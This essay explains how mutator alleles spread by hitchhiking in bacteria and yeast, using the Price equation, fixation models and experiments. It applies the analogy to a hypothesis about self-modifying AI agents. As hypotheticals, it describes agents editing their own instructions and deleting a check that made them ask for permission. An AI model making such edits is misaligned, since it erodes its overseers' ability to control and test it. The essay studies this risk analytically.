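# How self-modifying AI agents could spread the way mutator alleles do

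## What is a mutator, and what is being claimed about AI agents?

A mutator is an allele (one of the alternative versions of a gene) that raises the mutation rate across an organism's whole genome. Biologists also call an organism that carries such an allele a mutator. Mutator alleles can take over a population without directly benefiting the organisms that carry them. One hypothesis is that a readiness to rewrite oneself might spread among AI agents for the same reason, and bring unstable values with it.

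In the 1990s Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski measured mutation rates in twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that had been evolving in an unchanging laboratory environment. In three of the twelve, the rate had risen about a hundredfold, although theory gave reason to expect it to fall. One of the experimenters gives their explanation in the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution*. A bacterium with a raised mutation rate acquired a useful mutation before the rest of its population did. Its descendants inherited both the useful mutation and the raised rate, and they displaced their competitors until every member of the population carried both traits, a state called fixation.

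A cell copies its DNA before it divides, and a set of proteins corrects most of the copying errors. Mutators usually arise when a mutation disables a gene for one of these proteins, which leaves more errors uncorrected throughout the genome. *The First Steps of Adaptation of Escherichia coli to the Gut* reports that the mutation rate rises ten- to ten-thousand-fold, depending on the gene. Mutations are much more likely to break such a gene than to improve it, so mutators arise far more often than alleles that lower the rate. Raynes and Weinreich (2019), in *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent*, note that biologists have found mutators at considerable frequencies in infectious and harmless bacteria, viruses, and disease-causing fungi. Many cancers probably contain them too.

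An allele for drug resistance helps every bacterium that carries it whenever the drug is present. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) describes this as direct selection, in which the allele's identity determines its effect on fitness, the number of descendants a carrier can expect to leave. A broken repair gene has no such fixed effect, because two bacteria with the same fault acquire different mutations, and one may flourish while the other dies. The fault is under indirect selection, in which an allele's fate depends on the mutations that accompany it. Both kinds of selection can act on the same allele. Some RNA viruses do better the faster they copy their genomes, so a copying enzyme that skips proofreading could spread because of its speed alone, whatever errors it introduced. Raynes and Weinreich report that, outside some viruses, mutators do not generally seem to be advantageous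 in themselves.

Indirect selection works only while a mutator and the mutations it has caused stay together. Geneticists use the word "linkage" for the tendency of offspring to inherit two traits together. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* describes the *E. coli* lines above as strictly asexual. Each cell inherits a copy of its one parent's whole genome, so linkage is complete and a mutator stays with its mutations for as long as the lineage (an organism with all its descendants) lasts. In sexual reproduction, recombination shuffles the parents' chromosomes, so a useful mutation can end up in offspring that lack the mutator.

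Riding along in this way is called hitch-hiking, a term from Maynard Smith and Haigh's *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (1974). They worked out what happens to neutral alleles near a favourable one as it spreads. The neutral alleles that started on the same chromosome as the favourable one rise with it, and their alternatives decline. With recombination, the effect is very local. If a favourable allele has a 10 per cent advantage and starts at a frequency of one in a million, a neighbouring alternative falls to a tenth of its former frequency only if recombination separates the two positions in fewer than about four cases in ten thousand. Without recombination, the alternative disappears altogether, wherever it lies in the genome.

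Complete linkage also keeps a mutator together with the harmful mutations it causes. Kimura (1967), in *On the evolutionary adjustment of spontaneous mutation rates*, compared mutation to random changes in a blueprint, which impair the design more often than they improve it. In his worked example, an allele adds one mutation per hundred thousand copies at each of ten thousand genes, and each mutation reduces its carrier's fitness by 5 per cent. In a sexual population with free recombination, selection against that allele is about 1 per cent, and it grows stronger as recombination becomes rarer. Geneticists call the loss of fitness from harmful mutations load, and it is why most mutators fail. They probably emerge often, according to *Natural mismatch repair mutations mediate phenotypic diversity and drug resistance*, but selection typically purges them. The exceptions happen to produce a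 mutation beneficial enough to outweigh the damage, and how often that happens depends on mutation rates and population sizes.

Alfred Sturtevant, an American geneticist, noticed that mutation rates differ between species of fruit fly and between strains of one species, and that most visible mutations do harm. In 1937 he reasoned that selection should act on the genes that affect the rate, and asked why it had not driven the rate to zero (Zhang 2023, *The mutation rate as an evolving trait*). His answer was that "mutations are accidents, and accidents will happen" (quoted in Kondrashov 1995, *Modifiers of mutation-selection balance*). Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski (2011), in *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast*, trace the distinction between direct and indirect selection on mutation rates to Sturtevant's 1937 paper. Later theorists asked what rate would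 be best. Kimura looked for the rate that would minimise a species' total load. Egbert Leigh, whose papers on modifiers of the mutation rate began in 1970, calculated that under the simplest kind of environmental change the optimal rate equals the rate at which the environment changes. Maynard Smith and Haigh's mechanism, published in 1974, involves no optimum. When Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski applied it to their bacteria in 1997, they explained a rising mutation rate as a by-product of adaptation at other genes, whether or not the new rate suits the population.

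### The claim about AI agents

An AI agent here is a program built around a trained model that carries out tasks with some independence. Some agents can edit parts of themselves. The claim about them has five steps:

1. Agents differ in self-modification propensity, which is how often and how extensively they change their own code, memory, tools or weights.
2. Copies of an agent inherit its propensity.
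3. Agents that modify themselves more come upon more capability gains, meaning changes that improve task performance.
4. People, or automated systems acting for them, copy the agents that perform best.
5. The modifications that raise capability also shift, at least some of the time, what an agent pursues or refuses to do.

If all five hold, selecting AI agents purely for performance would fill the population with frequent self-modifiers whose values had changed in ways nobody chose.

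Suppose a company runs a hundred coding agents. Five of them rewrite their own instructions after every task, and the rest hardly ever do. Most of the rewrites achieve nothing or make the agent slightly worse. Then one of the five finds a better way to test its code, and the company replaces all hundred agents with copies of it. The company wanted the testing method, but now all hundred agents also rewrite their instructions after every task. They also inherit whatever else that agent had changed by then, which might include an edit that made it ask for permission less often.

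Fitness here is whatever determines how much people copy, run or build on an agent. If the company had picked the agent because it wanted agents that improve themselves, the propensity to self-modify would have spread by direct selection, much as the fast viral enzyme does, rather than by hitchhiking. Self-modification can also lower fitness directly, for example by using computing time or breaking runs. A real population would probably show a mixture of direct selection and hitchhiking, and anyone looking for a mutator effect would have to separate the two.

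This is a hypothesis by analogy. Biologists have watched mutators hitchhike in microbes. Researchers have studied parts of the process separately in AI agents, but no published experiment appears to have followed a population of agents through all five steps. The analogy is also loose in at least one important way. A broken repair gene produces errors regardless of whether they help, whereas an agent normally edits itself to do something better, and it or its developer can test an edit and discard it. The share of useful changes could therefore be much higher than in bacteria. That would make hitchhiking easier, but it might also mean that fewer unwanted changes survive to spread alongside the useful ones.

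The chain contains two associations, and either can fail without the other. The first link is the association between an agent's propensity to modify itself and gains in its capability. It fails if self-edits mostly break things, or if the gains that matter come from elsewhere, such as the firm that trains the underlying model and supplies it to every agent. Without this link, the propensity does not spread by hitchhiking, and the biology suggests that it would decline. In Kondrashov's model, which leaves out beneficial mutations, indirect selection always lowers the mutation rate.

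The second link is that self-modification is associated with value change. If only the first link holds, frequent self-modifiers take over and the population becomes more capable, but its values stay the same. If self-modification changes values without improving performance, some agents go wrong, but selection for performance does not make them more common. Those agents may still be dangerous individually, but that is a different problem from the one the hypothesis describes. The hypothesis also does not require the changed values to be useful. A value change that itself improved performance would spread by direct selection, with or without a mutator.

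### One change, or a tendency to keep changing

*Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* describes an *E. coli* population in which five mutations spread together and were in the majority by generation 5,802. One of the five had disabled *mutH*, a repair gene. To see which mutations were responsible for the spread, the researchers built ten strains. They made five by adding a different one of the mutations to the genome from before the spread, and the other five by reversing a different one in the genome from after it. They concluded from the strains' growth rates that the *mutH* mutation had hitchhiked on at least one of the other four.

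A passenger is a change that spreads because it sits in the same lineage as a favoured one. The broken *mutH* gene spread as a passenger does, but it then kept producing new mutations, which makes it a mutator. In the imagined company, the edit that made the agent ask for permission less often is a passenger, and the agent's habit of rewriting its instructions after every task corresponds to the mutator.

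If the hundred copies never edited themselves again, they would all share one value change, and a developer who discovered it in one copy could reverse it in all of them. If the habit of self-editing has spread as well, reversing that change won't prevent further edits. The copies become less alike, and a safety test from the day of copying describes them less and less accurately. Evidence for the mutator claim would have to show that the propensity to self-edit became more common because of the gains it produced. Finding an unwanted trait in thousands of copies shows only that passengers spread, which is hardly in doubt, since any widely copied agent passes its faults to its copies even if it has never modified itself.

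### What counts as a value change, and what copies inherit

A change in an agent's values here means a lasting shift in what it pursues or refuses to do, whether or not it has experiences or beliefs. A tester measures this by putting the agent through the same situations before and after a modification and comparing its behaviour. Each situation is repeated several times because the agent's responses vary. The tester might check whether the agent still refuses to help with a crime, stays within its permissions, and reports a failed test as a failure. One bad answer is not a value change. The shift has to persist across tasks, and for the evolutionary argument it also has to appear in later copies.

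A loss of skill does not count either. An agent that deletes the wrong file because it misread a path has become less competent. It has changed in the relevant sense if it reads the instruction to leave the file alone and deletes it anyway. Gains in skill are harder to separate from this kind of change. A more competent agent may complete harmful tasks that it used to attempt and fail, and on a crude test that looks like a new willingness to do them. Any measurement of the second link has to account for this, because the hypothesis is about modifications that raise capability.

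A copy of an agent can inherit four parts of the original. The weights are the numerical parameters the model acquired in training. Copying reproduces them exactly, and changing them normally takes further training. An ordinary program surrounds the model and includes the agent's standing instructions, its permissions and the loop that decides when to call the model. This program consists of files, so it is usually the easiest part for an agent to edit. Memory holds notes and records from earlier tasks, and a new copy may start with all of it or none. Tools are programs the agent can call, some of which it may have written itself, and many agents often share one set.

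A propensity to self-modify could lie in any of the four parts. It might be a disposition trained into the weights, a line in the surrounding program that schedules a revision after every task, a recommendation in memory to rewrite often, or a tool for editing the agent. A value change could also lie in any of them, and it need not be in the same part as the propensity or the capability gain.

Linkage is complete in an asexual bacterium because the cell copies everything when it divides. In AI agents, linkage depends on what the person or system doing the copying chooses to include. Someone who duplicates the whole agent gets the gain, the propensity and any altered values together. Someone who installs the improved testing tool in a different agent gets only the tool, unless the altered behaviour is written into it. If the company wipes memory at every copy, a habit recorded only in memory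 is not passed on, but an improvement in the program's code is.

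## How can a mutator spread without an advantage of its own?

If AI agents are always copied whole, a habit of self-editing will spread when agents that have it leave more copies, on average, than agents that don't. This can happen even when most edits do harm, because a ruinous edit removes only one agent, while a successful edit helps again in every later round of copying.

### The Price equation

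The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, divides any change in a trait's average value into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. In a population with several types of agent, type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population, has a trait value $z_i$, and leaves $w_i$ copies on average in one round. The trait can be anything measurable, such as the number of edits an agent makes per task. Across the whole population, the average number of copies is $\bar{w}$ and the average trait value is $\bar{z}$.

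A type that leaves more copies than average makes up more of the next round. It had a share $x_i$ of the originals, and it has a share $x_i w_i/\bar{w}$ of the copies. Copies can also differ from their originals, so let $d_i$ be the average difference in the trait between a copy of type $i$ and its original. The new average is

$$\bar{z}_{\text{new}} = \sum_i x_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\,(z_i + d_i).$$

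Subtracting the old average, $\sum_i x_i z_i$, leaves

$$\bar{z}_{\text{new}} - \bar{z} = \sum_i x_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar{w}} - 1\right) z_i \;+\; \sum_i x_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}}\, d_i .$$

Relative fitness, $w_i/\bar{w}$, averages exactly one across the population, so the first sum, the selection term, is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second sum, the transmission term, is zero when copies match their originals. Harris (2026) derives the equation the same way in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* and calls the second sum the mutation term.

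The equation follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any population whose members leave copies. It makes no predictions without fitness values, but it shows that a trait can spread without causing the extra copies. The selection term contains only the covariance between the trait and fitness, so a trait that does nothing for its carriers will become more common as long as it happens to be carried by the agents that leave more copies. Hitchhiking is the case where inheritance produces this covariance.

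For self-modification propensity, two types are enough to begin with. Give self-modifiers the value 1 and fixed agents, which never edit themselves, the value 0. The average of the trait is then the self-modifiers' share of the population, $p$. If every copy inherits the propensity, the transmission term disappears and the equation reduces to

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = p(1-p)\,\frac{w_M - w_F}{\bar{w}},$$

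where $w_M$ and $w_F$ are the average numbers of copies that self-modifiers and fixed agents leave. If self-editing costs nothing and earns nothing in itself, its edits are the only thing that can make $w_M$ differ from $w_F$.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a company runs 1,000 agents. Nine hundred are fixed and leave one copy each per round. The other 100 are self-modifiers. Each of these makes one edit, and the company then decides how many copies of it to make. Twenty of the edits succeed, and those agents leave two copies each. Ten edits ruin their agents, which leave none. The remaining 70 edits make no difference, so those agents leave one copy each.

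The self-modifiers leave 110 copies, an average of 1.1 each. There are now 1,010 agents, and the self-modifiers' share has risen from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent. The formula gives the same increase, since $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 1.01$ is about 0.009. If instead thirty edits ruin their agents and only fifty make no difference, the self-modifiers leave 90 copies, an average of 0.9 each, and their share falls to 9.1 per cent.

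Imperfect copying can reverse the first of these results. Suppose the habit of self-editing is stored as a note in the agent's memory, and one copy in ten loses the note. Of the 110 copies, 99 still edit themselves, and they make up 9.8 per cent of the population. The habit has become rarer even though the agents that had it left more copies, on average, than the others.

A single round also leaves out most of the benefit of a good edit, because an improved agent's copies inherit the improvement. The table follows the unfavourable case, in which thirty edits in a hundred are ruinous, over repeated rounds. An agent that has found the improvement leaves two copies in every round unless its latest edit ruins it. It can't find the improvement again, but it keeps editing at the same risk. The table's numbers are averages, rounded to whole agents.

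| Round | Self-modifiers without the improvement | Self-modifiers with it | Fixed agents | Self-modifiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 900 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25 | 76 | 900 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 13 | 116 | 900 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 334 | 900 | 27.2% |
| 9 | 0 | 918 | 900 | 50.5% |

Seventy per cent of improved agents survive their latest edit and leave two copies each, so the improved line grows 1.4-fold per round. The average self-modifier leaves 0.9 copies in the first round, 1.12 in the second and 1.28 in the third, although the odds of a ruinous edit stay the same. If copies did not inherit the improvement, the average would stay at 0.9, and self-modifiers would fall to 4 per cent of the population after nine rounds. The improvement also has to be large enough to outweigh the continuing damage. If more than half the edits were ruinous, the improved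 line would shrink even though each surviving agent left two copies.

Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run growth rate of everything descended from a given program. In the example it is 1.4 for the self-modifiers and 1 for the fixed agents, even though the self-modifiers do worse in the first round. Mutation can also make a type's descendants do worse than the type itself. In a standard biological model that Harris reviews, organisms on a high but narrow fitness peak lose to organisms on a lower, broader one, because most mutations push offspring off the narrow peak.

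A change in values can spread with the improvement in the same way. Suppose one of the twenty successful edits in the first round also deleted a check that made the agent ask for permission, and the deletion itself doesn't affect performance. After that round, two agents, or 0.2 per cent of the population, lack the check. Their line grows at the improved rate, and by round nine it numbers about thirty, or 1.6 per cent. In the Price equation, the deletion's first appearance counts under the transmission term and its later spread under the selection term.

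### How likely is one mutator to take over?

These averages work tolerably well for a hundred self-modifiers. But a new mutator in a bacterial population starts as a single cell, which may die before it has produced a useful mutation. Geneticists call random changes in an allele's frequency drift. If an allele is neutral, meaning that it has no effect on fitness, its frequency changes only by drift, and its chance of fixation equals its starting frequency. A neutral allele carried by one cell in a population of 1,000 therefore has a 0.1 per cent chance. Theorists say that selection favours a mutator if its chance of fixation is higher than a neutral allele's. Good and Desai's *Evolution of mutation rates in rapidly adapting asexual populations* (2016) is among the papers that Raynes and Weinreich cite for this comparison.

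Wylie, Ghim and colleagues (2008), in *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations*, start from a simple way of estimating the chance. Imagine that the number of mutators stays the same until some cell produces a beneficial mutation that sweeps, meaning that its descendants take over the whole population. If that cell is a mutator, the mutator allele becomes fixed, and if it isn't, the allele disappears. The mutators' chance of winning is then their share of all the mutations that the population supplies:

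$$P = \frac{x\,\mu_+}{x\,\mu_+ + (1-x)\,\mu_-},$$

where $x$ is the starting frequency of mutators, $\mu_+$ is their mutation rate and $\mu_-$ is everyone else's.

If one cell in a population of 1,000 is a mutator with 100 times the normal mutation rate, it supplies 100 mutations for every 999 from the other cells. Its share is 100 out of 1,099, or about 9 per cent, which is 91 times a neutral allele's chance of 1 in 1,000.

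That figure assumes that the population is strictly asexual, all cells start with the same fitness, and the environment doesn't change. It also assumes that a beneficial mutation is equally likely to succeed in a mutator or a non-mutator, and that the first one to succeed determines which type takes over. Finally, it assumes that mutators don't die out by chance before then and that harmful mutations don't reduce their fitness.

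Wylie and colleagues present the formula as a guide to thinking, and report that it usually fails to match their simulations. They were suspicious of it from the start because it leaves out population size, the size of the benefit and the proportion of harmful mutations. In the simulations, each genome was a string of ones and zeros, and individuals with more ones reproduced faster. At each step the program picked an individual, which might reproduce. If it did, another individual died to make room, and the offspring mutated at the rate it had inherited. Each run continued until all or none of the individuals were mutators.

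In most conditions, the mutators behaved as if they had a small, ordinary selective advantage, and each effectively had its own small, independent chance of spreading. Wylie and colleagues call the size of this apparent advantage the mutator's effective selection coefficient. It was always smaller than the benefit of a single good mutation, because a mutator has to produce that mutation first, and the mutation then has to survive drift.

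### What harmful mutations cost

Wylie and colleagues explain with a wager why harmful mutations, though far more common, don't always sink a mutator. A cell that acquires a harmful mutation was almost certain to leave no lasting descendants anyway, so the population loses one mutator. A cell whose beneficial mutation sweeps gains the whole population. If there are $N$ cells, and a beneficial mutation sweeps with probability $\pi$, mutating pays when

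$$N \times \pi \times (\text{beneficial rate}) > (\text{harmful rate}).$$

In the model, a beneficial mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ sweeps with probability close to $s$. The condition is then approximately $N\alpha s > 1$, where $\alpha$ is the proportion of mutations that are beneficial. The simulations closely matched this threshold as long as mutation was slow compared with selection.

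If one mutation in a hundred is beneficial and raises fitness by 10 per cent, selection favours mutators only in populations of more than about 1,000. The mutator's own rate doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling the rate doubles the good and the bad mutations alike. If one mutation in ten were beneficial, the threshold would fall to about 90. Agents that test their edits before keeping them might reach a similar proportion, which would put a company with a few hundred agents above the threshold.

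A mutator above the threshold may still have only a very small advantage. If its mutation rate is high enough for load to be the main limit, its effective selection coefficient is the benefit $s$ multiplied by the ratio of beneficial to harmful mutations. For example, if there is one beneficial mutation for every 99 harmful ones, and each beneficial mutation gives a 10 per cent advantage, the mutator does about as well as an allele with a direct advantage of 0.1 per cent. At much lower mutation rates, load hardly matters and drift is the main obstacle.

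Load also limits how strong a mutator can be. According to *Interference effects of deleterious and beneficial mutations in large asexual populations* (Jain, 2018), a mutator that has acquired a beneficial mutation can replace the ordinary type only if the benefit is larger than the extra rate of harmful mutation. A mutator with a 5 per cent benefit can't do so if it adds more than about five harmful mutations per hundred births, because its line would lose more fitness to harmful mutations than it gained from the beneficial one.

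The threshold population therefore depends on the mutator's strength once the mutation rate is high. A 2018 paper by Raynes, Wylie, Sniegowski and Weinreich left out load and calculated a single threshold for mutators of every strength, about 500 with the rates they used. Jain includes load and gets 555 for a mutator that mutates 100 times as fast as normal, 999 for one that mutates 500 times as fast and about 9,800 for 950 times. At 1,000 times, the benefit barely outweighs the harm. The corrected figures agree with the simulations in the 2018 paper.

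The severity of harmful mutations matters surprisingly little. In *Impacts of mutation effects and population size on mutation rate*, Jiang, Mu and colleagues (2010) simulated competitions between ten subpopulations that differed only in their mutation rates, from 0.0001 to 0.1 mutations per genome per generation. They ran each competition 300 times and recorded which rate won most often. Changing the average harm did not change the most successful mutation rate, but raising the average benefit from 0.5 to 3 per cent increased it from 0.005 to 0.05. Wylie and colleagues also found nearly the same results whether harmful mutations killed their carriers or only slowed them, provided that mutation was slower than selection, since a handicapped line eventually disappears in either case. If the same holds for AI agents, the proportion of edits that make an agent worse should matter more than how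 much worse they make it.

### When no useful mutations are left

A mutator with no beneficial mutation to hitchhike on is left with only the harmful mutations it causes. Jain and Nagar (2012), in *Fixation of mutators in asexual populations*, worked out what happens when every mutation is harmful and ordinary cells occasionally turn into mutators. In a very large population, selection removes mutators about as fast as new ones appear. If harmful mutations reduce fitness enough, the proportion of mutators settles at the rate at which ordinary cells turn into mutators, divided by the mutators' excess mutation rate.

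For *E. coli*, Jain and Nagar cite estimates that between one in a million and one in ten million ordinary cells become mutators each generation. Ordinary cells acquire about 0.002 mutations per genome, so a tenfold mutator acquires an extra 0.018. Mutators would then make up between one in 18,000 and one in 180,000 cells.

Mutators can still take over a finite population by random drift, without hitchhiking. Jain and Nagar left out the much rarer mutations that turn a mutator back into an ordinary cell, so in their model the ordinary type must eventually disappear. Once the population is large, the wait grows exponentially with its size, so this kind of takeover is mainly a risk in small populations. A small company could likewise end up with only self-modifying agents because it happened to copy a few of them, and you couldn't tell from their share alone whether this was chance or a mutator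 effect. Selection may also lower mutation rates again once useful mutations run out.

### When beneficial mutations compete

In a large population, several beneficial mutations can be spreading at once. If they are in different asexual lines, they can't all become fixed, because no offspring combines them. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher calculated how this affects the speed of adaptation, meaning the rate at which average fitness rises.

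In a small population, useful mutations are so rare that each one finishes its sweep before the next gets going. If beneficial mutations arise at a rate $U_b$ per individual and each raises fitness by $s$, the speed is

$$v = N U_b s^2 .$$

The population produces $N U_b$ beneficial mutations per generation, a fraction $s$ of them survive drift, and each survivor adds $s$ to fitness. So raising the mutation rate a hundredfold makes adaptation a hundred times as fast.

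The large-population result is very different:

$$v \approx \frac{2 s^2 \ln(Ns)}{\left[\ln(s/U_b)\right]^2}.$$

The speed of adaptation now depends on population size and mutation rate only through logarithms. With a benefit of 1 per cent and a beneficial mutation rate of one in ten million, a hundredfold increase in the rate makes adaptation less than three times as fast.

In a large asexual population, almost all new beneficial mutations are eventually lost. At any moment, a small leading group has several more beneficial mutations than the average individual, and its descendants will usually displace the carriers of beneficial mutations that arise outside it. Only the mutations that arise within this group add to the population's future fitness. Desai and Fisher therefore conclude that mutators are less effective in larger asexual populations.

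This is consistent with the finding that selection favours mutators only above a certain population size. A neutral allele that starts as one copy has a $1/N$ chance of taking over the population. That chance falls as the population grows, so a mutator can exceed it more easily even while each extra mutation helps less. But when Jain added competition to the calculation, strong mutators needed a substantially larger population to be favoured. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, where competition could also occur, the most successful mutation rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.003 to 0.02, as the population grew a thousandfold, from ten thousand to ten million.

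A comparable situation for AI agents would be one in which many self-modifiers find different improvements at the same time, but the company can copy only one agent whole. Most of the improvements would be lost, along with the agents that made them. The situation would be very different if developers could merge improvements from several agents, since merging partly does what recombination does.

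### Does a mutator's chance depend on how common mutators are?

Biologists have often described selection on mutators as frequency-dependent. On this view, mutators have the advantage only if there are enough of them to produce the winning mutation before the ordinary type does, and they are selected against when rare. This fits both the formula based on mutation supply and experiments in which mutator bacteria took over when they started above a certain frequency and vanished when they started below it.

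Raynes and Weinreich argue that the threshold is an illusion produced by small samples. They simulated populations of ten million in which mutators had a mutation rate a hundred times that of ordinary cells. Ordinary cells acquired one beneficial mutation for every hundred harmful ones, and each mutation raised or lowered fitness by 10 per cent. When they picked one run at random for each starting frequency, the results looked just like the experiments. When they averaged between a hundred thousand and a million runs at each frequency, the threshold disappeared. The average frequency of mutators dipped at first, because of mutational load, and then rose above its starting value at every starting frequency.

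A single mutator reached fixation with a probability of 0.00056. That is a poor chance, but it is 5,600 times better than the one in ten million of a neutral allele. It is also 56 times better than the supply formula would give, which is about one in 100,000. If every mutator has the same chance $P_1$, whatever the others do, then the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - P_1)^n .$$

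Raynes and Weinreich found that this matched their results at every starting frequency. It gives mutators about a 5 per cent chance of winning if they start with a hundred, 43 per cent with a thousand and 99.6 per cent with ten thousand. Someone who ran one population at each number would probably see the mutators lose with a hundred and win with ten thousand, and might conclude that selection had changed direction somewhere in between.

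They ran the same test on two other kinds of mutation. One gave its carriers a constant 1 per cent advantage, and single runs again showed a threshold that did not appear in the averages. The other was harmful below a frequency of 20 per cent and helpful above it. For this mutation the threshold also appeared in the averages, as it should when selection really depends on frequency.

The argument persuades me least where it is most general: the simulations cover one set of rates and one population size.

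But Wylie and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with different simulations. When they held the number of mutators constant and increased the rest of the population, the mutators' chance of spreading barely changed, whereas the supply formula predicts a steep fall.

It is harder to explain why competition from the ordinary type hinders mutators so little. Wylie and colleagues' equations become the supply formula when beneficial mutations are plentiful enough, but their simulations usually didn't match it. They trace the error to the equations' assumption that a winning mutation sweeps through the population instantly. With a benefit of 10 per cent and a population of ten million, a sweep takes roughly 140 generations, while drift typically eliminates a neutral newcomer in about 16. Most mutators that die out therefore do so before a rival's sweep could remove them. The equations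 matched the simulations better when benefits were very large and sweeps were quick, but Wylie and colleagues say they don't fully understand the discrepancy.

The 9 per cent figure for one mutator in 1,000 therefore depends on population size. At the rates Raynes and Weinreich used, Wylie and colleagues' formula gives a single mutator in a population of 1,000 a chance of about 0.1 per cent, no better than a neutral allele's. In a population of ten million, the same frequency means ten thousand mutators, and one of them is almost certain to succeed.

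Rare mutators usually die out even when selection favours them. If three populations each started with a hundred mutators in ten million cells, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that the mutators lost in all three. Raynes and Weinreich point out that the experiments that reported a threshold had only a few populations at each starting frequency.

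## What have experiments with bacteria and yeast shown?

*Competition between high and low mutating strains of Escherichia coli* (1983), by Chao and Cox, is the best-known experimental paper to report a threshold for mutators. They grew two strains together in chemostats, vessels that take in fresh nutrients continuously and drain at the same rate. The strains differed only in *mutT*, a repair gene that did not work in the mutator. The mutator displaced the ordinary strain when it started above a critical frequency and declined when it started below it.

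Raynes and Weinreich attribute the threshold in this and other experiments to having too few cultures. This experiment is good evidence that mutators can win, but not that selection acts against them when they are rare.

Mutators can quickly displace ordinary bacteria when the two start in equal amounts. *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* describes four such cultures, two fed on lactate and two on glycerol, in which the mutators lacked the repair gene *mutS*. By about generation 200, ordinary bacteria made up less than 0.1 per cent of every culture.

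### Yeast in large and small populations

In *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size* (2018), Raynes, Wylie and colleagues ran enough competitions to measure how often mutators win. They deleted the repair gene *MSH2* from baker's yeast, which raised its mutation rate about twentyfold, and mixed these mutators in equal numbers with ordinary cells. Each population grew to about 800,000 cells, and then they moved a small sample into fresh medium, where it grew to the same size again.

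They repeated this for 225 to 250 generations with samples of three sizes. They counted a mutator as having won if it reached 95 per cent of the population, and as having lost if it fell to 5 per cent.

| Cells in each sample | Competitions | Mutators won | Mutators lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 276 | 162 (59%) | 25 (9%) | 89 |
| About 80 | 275 | 112 (41%) | 124 (45%) | 39 |
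| About 20 | 273 | 53 (19%) | 208 (76%) | 12 |

A neutral allele that starts at 50 per cent should win about as often as it loses. The mutators won far more often than that with samples of 8,000 cells, about as often with samples of 80, and far less often with samples of 20. This agrees with the theory that mutators need a large population, and the changeover fell within the range the researchers' simulations had predicted, between about 50 and 1,000 cells.

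All the populations reached the same size before each transfer, so they differed in how many cells founded the next cycle. If the number of founders also matters for AI agents, a company that runs thousands of agents but rebuilds the population from the best few after every round would effectively have a small population.

Very small populations can also die out. In *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017) kept populations of mutator bacteria very small. Those that went extinct tended to be ones whose already high mutation rates had risen further.

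### How do researchers tell hitchhiking from a direct benefit?

A mutator may take over without hitchhiking on a beneficial mutation. Repairing DNA takes energy and time, so losing a repair gene might help the cell directly. The mutator might also spread by genetic drift.

The yeast competitions rule out a fixed direct effect of losing *MSH2* as the whole explanation. If the loss simply helped or simply harmed the cells, the same strain should have won more often at every population size. Instead, the strain that won more often changed with population size, as one would expect if the mutators depended on rare beneficial mutations and were harmed by common deleterious ones.

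Raynes and colleagues also measured the fitness of some of the winners. In large populations, every winning mutator line they tested was fitter than its ancestor, so it had acquired at least one beneficial mutation. In small populations, some winning mutators were fitter than their ancestors, but others were no fitter or even less fit, which suggests that the latter won by drift. Most of the ordinary strains that won in small populations had not measurably improved either, and probably won because the mutators they competed with were accumulating harmful mutations.

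The researchers told the two strains apart by fluorescent labels, and found that one label gave its carriers an advantage of about 1 per cent. To keep this from biasing the results, they put that label on the mutators in half of the competitions and on the ordinary cells in the other half. When they tested the winners' fitness, they compared mutators only with mutators, so that the mutators' higher load would not distort the result.

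The mutators in Lenski's twelve long-term populations of *E. coli* arose on their own. Since 1988 his laboratory has kept the bacteria in flasks with a little glucose. Every day it moves a hundredth of each culture to a new flask, where the bacteria go through between six and seven generations. In lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017) dates the first three mutator populations to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500. The populations were adapting quickly at the time, with average fitness up 37 per cent after 2,000 generations and 70 per cent after 20,000.

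*Fitness evolution and the rise of mutator alleles in experimental Escherichia coli* (Shaver, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2002) identified the mutations that had raised the mutation rate in three such populations. These mutations had spread too fast for drift to explain. In two of the populations, fitness also rose substantially as the mutators took over. This would be expected if the mutators had hitchhiked, but also if they had been directly beneficial, since a repair defect that made cells grow faster would raise fitness too.

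To separate those two explanations, researchers have to measure the effect of the repair defect separately from that of the mutations it later causes. The *mutH* study described earlier did this by adding and removing single mutations. Researchers can also compare strains before they have had time to evolve. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* cites *E. coli* experiments in which strains with higher mutation rates often won within 100 generations, although they had been no fitter at the start. A developer could run a similar test on self-modifying agents by switching off self-editing in some copies of an agent, then comparing their performance with that of the other copies before any edits and again many rounds later.

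A mutator can also succeed without making the whole population adapt much faster. Six of the twelve long-term populations had become mutators by generation 50,000, and their adaptation sped up only slightly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* followed ordinary and repair-deficient *E. coli* for 900 days, with daily transfers of a tenth, a ten-thousandth or a ten-millionth of each culture. Populations that started with higher mutation rates did not gain fitness faster. Hitchhiking requires only that the mutator's descendants outcompete the cells around them, so a company could end up with agents that modify themselves often but perform little better.

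### Which mutations does a mutator produce?

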